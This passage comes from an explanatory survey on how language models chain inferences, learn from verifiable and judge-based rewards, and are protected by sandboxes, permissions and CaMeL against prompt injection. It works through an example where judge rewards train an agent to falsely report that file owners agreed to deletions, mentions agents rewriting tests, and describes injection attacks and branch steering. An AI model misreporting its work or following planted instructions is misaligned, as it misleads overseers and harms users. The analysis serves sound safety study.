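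An invented example with three variables shows the arithmetic. Let $A$ be whether a server keeps detailed logs, $B$ whether its disk fills up, and $C$ whether its database stops. Guides to logging discuss $A$ and $B$, database manuals discuss $B$ and $C$, and no document mentions $A$ and $C$ together. Disks fill up on 80% of servers with detailed logs and 10% of the others. Databases stop on 90% of servers with a full disk and 5% of the others. If logging affects the database only by filling the disk, then for a server with detailed logs

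$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.73.$$

For a server without detailed logs, the same calculation gives 0.135. A model that skips the disk step has no examples linking logs to databases. Prystawski and colleagues found that networks without such examples tend to answer with the overall rate of the outcome. If one server in five keeps detailed logs, that rate is about 25%, and the model would give this answer for servers with or without them.

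The researchers also proved a version of this result. They assumed that the variables form a chain, that only neighbouring pairs appear together in training, and that a penalty pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities. For a pair that never appears together, only the penalty affects the direct estimate, so it is 50% for a yes-or-no variable. Going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate, though some bias remains because the penalty also distorts each link. In the server example, if the penalty moved each link a tenth of the way towards 50%, the chain would give 68%, which is much closer to the true 73% than the direct estimate is.

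To test the idea on trained networks, the researchers generated ten random systems of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small language model on a million samples from each. Each sample included only a neighbourhood of variables that affect one another. In each system, 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The models estimated the probabilities for these pairs much better when they first generated values for other variables. They could also choose useful variables themselves, and in 70% of cases the ones they generated accounted for all the influence of the known variable on the target.

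Intermediate steps made little difference when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. When the samples grouped largely unrelated variables, the models did not learn reliable links that they could chain together. A model that was trained on all the variables, including the tested pairs, and answered directly needed over three times as much training to match one that learned from local samples and used intermediate steps.

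Programming text probably has the same local structure, since a function usually sits beside its documentation and an error message beside its fix. But the experiment used small networks and artificial variables, so it shows that locality can make chaining work without measuring how much of a commercial model's skill comes from it. Larger models depend heavily on writing out steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the sum of several dictionary values in a single reply, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six without written reasoning. The reasoning model R1, built on the same base, added over 100, and GPT-5 added 2,176. R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of written reasoning.

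Chaining fails when the steps leave out a connection. If detailed logging also slowed the database directly, 73% would be too low, and a model could not learn this from documents that never mention logging and the database together.

### Eight attempts at a median

A single coding problem shows how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works. Suppose the model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. One round of training has five steps:

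1. The model writes eight different programs.
2. A test program runs each of them in a sandbox. One test supplies the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 9, whose median is 3. Six of the programs return 4, because they pick one of the two middle numbers instead of averaging them.
3. The two programs that pass every test receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The successful programs now have a score of +0.75 and the failed ones −0.25.
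5. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful programs become more probable and those in the failed programs less probable.

For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the score in step 4 is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) uses this simple form of it. Other versions also divide the scores by their spread and limit how far one update can shift the probabilities. The reward itself takes very little code. An example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the tests with a three-second time limit and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

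If all eight of the model's programs for a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) drops such problems from the update. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would fail all eight times in more than 99% of cases. A model therefore needs some skill before practice can help, and it gets much of that skill from text. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's.

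DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest evidence of what such rewards can do without human demonstrations. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers trained it directly from a base model and rewarded only correct results and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that habits such as checking its own work emerged during training. But the finished R1 model did not do much better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks, so success on short problems did not automatically extend to large projects.

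Developers can also reward a whole session of work. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent edits an application over many turns. A verifier then copies the permitted edits into a clean version, rebuilds it, and tests both the requested change and the existing functions. If anything fails, the reward is zero. The verifier also rejects changes to the scoring files, so an agent cannot earn the reward by rewriting the tests.

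The reward still covers only what the tests check. A median function might return the right number every time but reorder the user's list as a side effect, which could break another part of the program.

### Seeing what the code does

A model can also use test results while it works. *RLEF* (2024) treats code as an action and the result of running it as an observation. If its median function returned 4 instead of 3, the model would receive that result and try again. A separate set of tests would then determine the reward for its final version. This kind of training taught models to use feedback over several attempts.

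An error message shows what happened when the model's own code ran, so in Pearl's terms it is evidence about an intervention. Training on such results is one remedy for auto-suggestive delusion.

Meta trained its Code World Model to predict these consequences directly. The 32-billion-parameter language model learned from records of programs running, before reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics (*CWM*, 2025). The records list each statement followed by the values of the variables (*Debugging code world models*, 2026). If a program calls a function with $x = 3$ and runs the line `v = x + 1`, the next state records that $v$ is 4. In Hu and Shu's terms, the model learns a transition probability in which the action is a line of code.

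*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes its model as reliable at predicting Python programs line by line, and reports that the training records covered more than 120 million functions. A language model can therefore learn to predict the consequences of actions when it has records of the state before and after each one. Such records are easy to produce in Python, but no comparable record exists of what colleagues know or need before and after someone deletes a directory.

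### One error in a hundred steps

Even reliable steps may not be reliable enough for a long task. LeCun argued in 2023 that small errors doom language models on long outputs, and Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, set out the calculation before disputing it. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing 100 steps is

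$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

But an agent can check its steps and redo the faulty ones. If its checks catch nine errors in ten and it repairs those correctly, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

Over 1,000 steps, the chance is back to about 37%. Checking has made tasks about ten times longer feasible but hasn't removed the limit. Small gains in accuracy can also greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues give the number it can complete with probability $s$ as $\ln s / \ln p$, where $p$ is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps from 69 to 693.

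The assumption of equal, independent errors is also doubtful. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. They argue that the other tokens become easier to predict as the text grows, so reliability depends mainly on a small number of decisions. This would make long outputs more reliable than the formula implies, but the paper combines other people's findings and does not fit its model to data. Errors may also do more damage than the formula assumes, since models not trained to reason made more mistakes after seeing earlier mistakes. Telling those models to verify their answers only partly solved the problem.

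*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. For each move, the system made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and accepted an answer once it led every alternative by three votes. It discarded overlong or badly formatted replies because these were more often wrong.

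If a correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with one wrong alternative, the chance that it wins by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

When $p = 0.99$, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 99%. Voting works only if separate calls tend to make different mistakes. If every copy of a model wrongly treats "old_runs" as an unused directory, voting won't catch the error.

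The puzzle was also unusually suitable because the prompt supplied a winning strategy and the positions of the disks contained nearly everything the model needed for its next move. Meyerson and colleagues were therefore testing execution rather than planning. Their program could also reject a bad move before it took effect, whereas an agent that permanently deletes a file by mistake may have no way to undo it.

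### Twelve hours or sixteen minutes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times people on the tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, but by then the models could solve most of METR's hardest tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

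A 50% success rate would be too low for most work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that measuring task length at that rate doesn't address reliability at all, and he credits much of the recent improvement to code interpreters and other tools around the models. Task lengths are much shorter at a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a length of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

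Benchmarks also favour the kind of task models can practise. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program must be able to score all of METR's tasks, which excludes work that requires value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, and few penalise mistakes. Training with verifiable rewards also requires automatic scoring, so these benchmarks probably show the models at their best.

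Data from inside AI companies suggest a much shorter range. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI, and found 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the METR-based estimates three to four times as long.

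Language models are improving quickly on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

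Open-ended improvement is harder for agents than a task with a clear finish. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimated that for any budget above $3,300, people were a cheaper choice than even the best agent.

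### Why longer tasks fail

An AI agent's risk of failure appears to decline as a task goes on, according to a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that success falls by the same proportion with each extra hour, as it would if long tasks failed only through independent slips. Under that model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, but for Claude Opus 4.5 they were less than a tenth as long. After Hamilton's reanalysis, Ord withdrew his model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length they predict at 99% reliability.

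*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that even the decline in the risk of failure may be an illusion. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each, or it might always complete half of them and never the others. In the second case, the tasks it survives longest are the ones that suit it, so its risk seems to fall with time. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two cases. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

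Many failures therefore seem to depend on the particular task rather than on random errors along the way. Retrying or taking a vote among several answers won't help much with a task that a model consistently gets wrong. Researchers would have to vary the length of the same task to measure how much length itself matters.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing programs for simulated 3D worlds with different numbers of linked stages. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high as they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex program, so the software around a model also affects how well it keeps a long sequence consistent. Tests of single stages can miss such failures. On the shared server, a clean-up script and a reporting script might each pass their own tests even though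 the first deletes a file the second needs at the end of the month.

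## Extending programming and local logic to broader tasks

Tests can miss some of a program's faults, but many requests come with no tests at all. A holiday itinerary or an incident report, for example, can't be run to see whether it works. Researchers have tried to give such tasks some of the advantages of programming by having models translate requests into programs, putting checkers around the models, rewarding answers that another model approves, and training models to reason about ordinary web pages.

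### Translating the request

In *PAL* (2022), a language model translates a problem stated in words into a short program, and a Python interpreter runs it. The model still has to break the problem into steps, but the interpreter does the calculation, where models often make mistakes. Across 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks, this method was more accurate than much larger models.

For planning problems, language models usually translate the task into a formal language called PDDL. One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. A second file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A conventional search program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A sound planner's answer is correct for the files it received, but the files may not describe what the user wanted.

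In 2024, language models often made mistakes when translating planning problems into formal descriptions. *Planetarium* (2024) found that GPT-4o's descriptions were valid and seemed correct in 94.4% of cases, but were actually correct in only 24.8%. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) describes one cause, using a puzzle about stacked blocks. A person who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing lies on it, so it is free to move. Models often left out this fact, which, as in LeCun's car wash example, is too obvious for people to write down. The planner then found no solution or a wrong one.

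Newer models do better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, supplied the actions and objects and asked six models from 2025 to translate only the goal. The models each handled 92% to 96% of the 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the supplied actions and objects, and the models should have reported this. In total, the six models wrote a formal goal anyway in 18 cases and rejected a goal they could have translated in nine.

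On the shared server, the more dangerous mistake would be writing a formal goal for something the language can't express. Suppose the employee asks the model to free 200 gigabytes without deleting anything a colleague needs, and the model translates "needs" as "has opened in the past 90 days". The disk holds 60 gigabytes of caches, 150 gigabytes of old results unopened for eight months, and 80 gigabytes of results opened last week. A solver will delete the caches and the old results, which frees 210 gigabytes and satisfies every condition. If a colleague needs the old results for an annual audit, the solver has no way to detect that.

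Reasoning models often solve the task themselves before they write the program, which creates a less obvious problem. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, collected 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block stacking. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the reasoning traces they tried or ruled out particular answers. Most programs still computed the answer from scratch, but about 9% relied on the answer in the reasoning. When that answer was wrong, all 19 programs that simply printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were correct. A user who sees only that a program ran might trust a printed guess as if a solver had found it. The researchers eliminated 97% of this behaviour, with no loss of accuracy, by hiding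 the problem's values behind placeholders until the program ran.

Programs can also serve as training material for reasoning in words. In *CodeIO*, Li, Guo and Yang gave models a program and trained them to reason in ordinary language from an input to the output, or from an output to a possible input. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The models improved on symbolic, scientific, logical, mathematical and commonsense tasks. A model trained this way can apply what it learned without translating each new request into code, but the training covers only processes that someone could write as a program.

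A later method, ExecVerify, adds rewards for questions about single steps, such as which line runs next or what value a variable holds. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ExecVerify scores these questions separately, so a model can earn credit for reasoning that contradicts itself. For example, a model might claim that $x$ is 5 and $x+1$ is 3, and be rewarded for the second claim because $x$ was really 2.

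### Letting a checker send the plan back

Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the standard definition. A transition function $\gamma(s,a)$ returns the state that follows when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$, and has no value if the action is impossible there. A plan $a_1,\dots,a_T$ is valid if every step

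$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

has a value and the final state $s_T$ is a goal state. A checker only has to go through the steps in order.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model can't plan or check plans by itself, but is a good source of ideas. It proposes a framework, LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and outside checkers test it. If a checker finds a fault, the model receives a description of the fault and tries again. The system only outputs plans that have passed the checkers, so a poor model produces an accepted plan less often, but the accepted plans are no less reliable.

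Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the framework in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) and printed one exchange in detail. A user wanted a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400.

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote an itinerary with a flight, attractions, restaurants and a room.
2. A first checker made sure that the software could read the itinerary.
3. Other checkers compared it with the travel data and the rules. They found that the trip was too short for the room's minimum stay, and that the breakfast on the third day was invalid or missing from the data.
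4. The software put the request, the rejected itinerary and both complaints into a new prompt and asked for a corrected version.

The loop ends when all the checkers approve or after ten attempts. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved.

| Task in Gundawar and colleagues | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o with checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checkers |
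|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel with budgets and bookings | 8 | 24 | 4 | 25 |
| Routes through several cities | 3 | 40 | 39 | 47 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49 | 60 | 57 | 70 |
| Finding a time in shared calendars | 56 | 83 | 73 | 89 |

The checkers used the benchmark's own grading code, so the model had up to ten attempts, with feedback from the grader between them. The extra attempts don't explain all of the improvement. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the checkers reported only that a time didn't work than when they gave full feedback. Reporting one error at a time worked about as well as listing them all. Removing options that the checkers had already rejected also helped, raising GPT-4o's success rate on travel requests from 21% to 36%.

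Even with checkers, the models found no acceptable itinerary for about three-quarters of the travel requests. A checker can only choose among the plans that the model generates. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with feedback from a checker, the model solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. When they disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, because it could hardly produce a plausible plan to correct.

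Recent results count against the claim that language models can't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning problems in PDDL and gave them to language models without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three classical planners solved 234 within 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names, although its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure.

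Their result weakens the case for outside checkers less than it seems to. The researchers used a validation program to discard wrong plans, because a language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the problems, and someone who used its plans without checking them could not have known which ones. The planners also ran on a single processor core, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

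A checker can only enforce the rules it contains. On the shared server, it could simulate each proposed deletion and reject any that removed a file a scheduled job reads. It would need a complete list of jobs, and it would still approve deleting the audit data if the audit was recorded only in somebody's diary. The travel benchmark avoids this problem because the prompt and the data contain all the relevant information.

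### Rewards from a judge

Nobody can write an exact checker for a clear explanation or a tactful email. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another model judge whether each is met. If $s_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Reinforcement learning then works as it does with unit tests. OpenAI's deliberative alignment used a reward of this general kind.

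The trouble is that the model learns whatever raises the judge's score. Suppose an agent writes a report after each clean-up, and the judge gives equal weight to whether the report lists the deleted files, gives a reason, confirms that the owners agreed, and is easy to read. The agent never contacted the owners. In one round of training, it writes eight reports, all clear and otherwise complete. Six admit that nobody asked the owners and score 0.75. Two claim that the owners agreed and score 1. The average is 0.8125, so the false reports receive

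$$1 - 0.8125 = +0.1875$$

and the honest ones −0.0625. Training makes the false claim more probable, and the average score goes up. A developer who watched only the score would conclude that the reports were improving.

In this example, the developer could fix the reward by giving the judge a log of the agent's messages, so that the judge can check one criterion against it. The agent might then message the owners too late for them to answer and report that nobody objected. The judge can't use a log to check other criteria, such as whether the reason for a deletion was good.

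Early evidence suggested that language models were poor judges of correctness. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. It was no better at recognising a correct colouring than at producing one. When it criticised its own answers, its results got worse because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones. In their framework, Kambhampati and colleagues therefore let language models judge style and preferences but leave correctness to conventional programs.

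Judges have improved since then. Amonkar and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B to decide whether a paragraph of reasoning was doing the solver's job, and it agreed with a person on 103 of 110 paragraphs. But the models that wrote those paragraphs had not been trained against it. If the judge is wrong about 6% of ordinary paragraphs, reinforcement learning can steer a model towards the kinds of writing it misjudges, and the judge could then be much less accurate on that model's output.

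Discouraging a visible fault can also just make it appear in another form. Amonkar and colleagues added warnings to the prompt, a much weaker pressure than thousands of rounds of training. Solver-like reasoning fell by about a quarter, but some programs now contained a fixed order of visits that the model had already worked out, instead of a finished itinerary.

Developers can detect this by comparing the training judge's ratings over time with those of a second judge or a panel of people kept out of the training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the others level off, the model has probably started to learn that judge's preferences. These comparisons need some independent measure of quality. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that essay writing has no formal measure of quality, which makes it hard to establish whether a model's criticism of its own essays helps.

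### Hidden thoughts about ordinary text

Checkers and judges both require someone to choose the tasks. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by teaching a model to reason about whatever comes next on a web page. Their experiment predates today's reasoning models, but no other method here learns so directly from ordinary text.

After every token of a document, the model writes several short hidden thoughts. It then predicts the next words both with and without each thought, and a small additional network decides how much weight the prediction made with the thought should get. If $p_j$ is the probability that the combined prediction gives to the words that really follow after thought $j$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the thoughts at that point, the thought earns

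$$r_j = \log p_j - \log \bar p.$$

Suppose one thought leads to a probability of 0.4 and another to 0.1. The average is 0.25, so the first thought gets a reward of $\log(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.47$ and the second about −0.92. Training makes the first kind of thought more common. The researchers ignored negative rewards because doing so made training more stable.

On one page about how magnesium reacts with nitrogen, the model generated a helpful thought that began to write out the reaction, starting from magnesium. This made it easier to predict that the next step was to heat the metal. Thoughts made little difference to predicting the average token but helped more with difficult ones, such as the start of the next step in a proof. This fits the account of local inference, since an intermediate step helps only when the next word isn't already obvious.

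The researchers applied the method to Mistral 7B, a small base model, using web pages rich in mathematics. Although the model was not trained on the test questions, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on commonsense questions. With more varied web text, accuracy rose less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts helped more. The thoughts also improved the model's ordinary written reasoning. On 128 of the mathematics problems, they raised accuracy from 40.6% to 47.7% when the model solved each problem eight times and gave its most frequent answer.

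The method takes a lot of compute because the model generates many tokens of thought for each token of text. In several runs, accuracy on the questions began to fall as training continued. Zelikman and colleagues did not try it on a larger model or on one trained from scratch.

The reward also limits what such a model could learn about acting. Training rewards a thought for helping to predict what the author wrote, even if the author was wrong. On a forum where people often delete a directory and regret it a week later, the thought "this person hasn't checked" would help predict the next post. It would not make the model check before issuing its own commands, because nothing the model does during training has consequences outside the document.

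Later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, learned to write out their reasoning mainly from problems with checkable answers. This focuses compute on questions where reasoning is likely to help. But the training again relies on chosen tasks, so the models' usefulness on other tasks depends on how well it transfers.

### What mathematics training does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and another learned through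 reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

| Test in Huan and colleagues | Base model | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Questions about plans and actions | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
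| Following instructions exactly | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Recognising made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Two copies of a model, one trained to imitate solutions and the other trained with reinforcement learning, both improved greatly at mathematics. The copy trained by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions and got worse at programming, while the other improved on every test in the table. The researchers found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's choice of words much less. For a request to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets, it substantially altered the ranking of only 14 tokens, while imitation altered 158. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more useful for solving a hard equation than for writing an email.

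The two methods also used different training text, since the imitating copy learned from another model's solutions while the other learned from its own attempts. A copy that imitated its own correct solutions might have kept more of its other skills, so the experiment doesn't establish that supervised training caused the loss. Wu and colleagues' failed attempt to teach self-correction with artificial mistakes also suggests that the source of the examples matters.

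How much reasoning transferred is harder to judge, because a test on which the base model scored very low can dominate the index that Huan and colleagues use. They average each test's percentage gain over the base model and divide by the same average for mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index is about 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. The score on questions about plans rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a gain of 511%, which accounts for about 87% of the total gain on other reasoning tasks. Questions within a conversation account for about 88% of the total gain on tasks that need little reasoning.

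Base models often don't answer in the form a test requires, which may be why this one scored around 10% on both planning tests. If so, learning to state an answer at all would look like a large gain in planning, which might also explain why imitation produced just as large a gain. Without those two tests, the average gains from reinforcement learning are about 26% on other reasoning tasks and 8% on the rest, compared with 176% in mathematics. Some skill still seems to have transferred, most clearly to programming, which resembles mathematics.

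Other evidence is mixed. *CodeIO* reports that training on programs improved performance even on commonsense questions. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's tenfold lead over GPT-4.1 on planning problems comes from its training in reasoning. They are probably right, but OpenAI has not published the training tasks, which may have included planning. R1's gains on short problems barely extended to software engineering benchmarks. *Self-Jailbreaking* also reports that harmless training in mathematical or programming reasoning can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

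### Separating reasoning from exam technique

A study of general transfer would have to separate better reasoning from better test-taking. Researchers could start from one open base model, such as Olmo 3, and train several copies with equal amounts of computing. Some would learn mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning. A control copy would earn a reward for any answer in the requested format, right or wrong. Another would practise the target task directly, to show how much there was to learn. For each target task, the researchers would calculate

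$$T = \frac{S_{\text{maths}} - S_{\text{format}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{format}}},$$

where each $S$ is a copy's score on that task. If the format copy scored 40%, the mathematics copy 46% and the directly trained copy 70%, $T$ would be $6/30 = 0.2$. Mathematics would have taught a fifth of what direct practice did. The score of the untrained base model, which exaggerates transfer in the existing comparison, doesn't enter the formula.

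Two more copies of the model would be trained to imitate correct solutions, one using its own and the other using another model's. If only the second lost its ability to follow instructions, the source of the solutions would be the cause.

The researchers should choose the target tasks before training and make some of them very different from mathematics and code. They could invent an office with messages, calendars and shared files, and decide beforehand who would need which directory. The model would have to work out who a deletion would harm, and a program could grade its answer. In some cases the messages would not contain enough information to tell, and the correct answer would be to ask a particular person.

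A $T$ clearly above zero on nearly all the targets, in repeated training runs, would be evidence of general transfer. A high average due to only one or two targets would not be enough. If training on mathematics helped with programming and puzzles but $T$ stayed near zero in the invented office, developers would have to build training tasks about other people's needs and decide how to grade those without an answer key.

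## What external safeguards catch, miss and cost

An external safeguard can stop a harmful deletion even if the agent has learned nothing about other people's needs. The safeguard needs rules or information that distinguish that deletion from a harmless one, and it must still let the agent do its job.

That can be hard. In the earlier request to free 200 gigabytes, the only sign that a colleague needs the old results for an audit is a note in her diary.

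### Limiting what the agent can reach

An administrator can run the agent under an account that may delete files only in the cache directories. The operating system will then block every other deletion, whatever command the model writes, and the audit data will survive. But the administrator has to decide in advance which directories are safe, and the agent can free only the 60 gigabytes of caches. The restriction also doesn't protect files inside the caches, so if a researcher has put the only copy of a dataset there, the agent can delete it.

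More precise permissions would let the agent do more, but somebody has to write them for each request. A system called Progent has the agent's own model write them. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent and other defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The agents worked on office, chat, banking and travel tasks while text hidden in the material they read tried to redirect them, which is known as prompt injection. Progent blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents attempted during attacks, yet some attacks still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Software enforced the permissions exactly as written, so an attack could still succeed if the model wrote a permission that was too broad.

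The administrator could also have the agent clean up a copy of the disk in a sandbox with no network connection, then inspect the result before touching the real files. Running the monthly report on the copy would show whether the agent had deleted a file the report needs. Missing audit data would cause no failure, because no program on the disk uses it. The copy also requires a second disk, and the sandbox offers no protection when someone carries out the deletions on the real one.

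Most sandboxes also need openings, because an agent with no access to anything is of little use. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on defending company systems, gives the example of a sandbox that permits email. A hidden instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, because the sandbox controls whether the agent can use email but doesn't track where a message's contents came from.

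### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, the system discussed in that paper, does track where information came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program. On the shared server, it could work like this:

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but no file contents. It writes a program that lists the directories, has the note in each one read, and deletes those whose notes describe them as temporary.
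2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and reports whether each directory is temporary.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records the origin of every value. Before each tool call it can apply a policy, such as refusing to delete a backup because of a note that anyone could have written.

If one of the notes contains an instruction to delete the backups, the planning model never receives it, so it can't add that step to the program. But if somebody has wrongly labelled the audit data as temporary in a note, the program will delete the data unless a policy forbids it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the program already contained both branches and the note only determined which one the interpreter followed.

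CaMeL does not check whether the plan is sensible, so it would not stop a program that used the earlier 90-day rule and deleted the audit data. CaMeL also needs someone to document the format of each tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any results.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, in teams where one agent delegates to others. Across 949 tasks with planted instructions, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all succeeded because text that one agent had treated as data reached the next as part of its instructions. A version that keeps data and instructions separate throughout the team stopped every attack in the test.

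On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Closing the gap between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5, so CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task success with no measurable gain in security. But these were standard attacks, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

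For small open-weight models, the cost was much higher.

| Defence in Xu and colleagues | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
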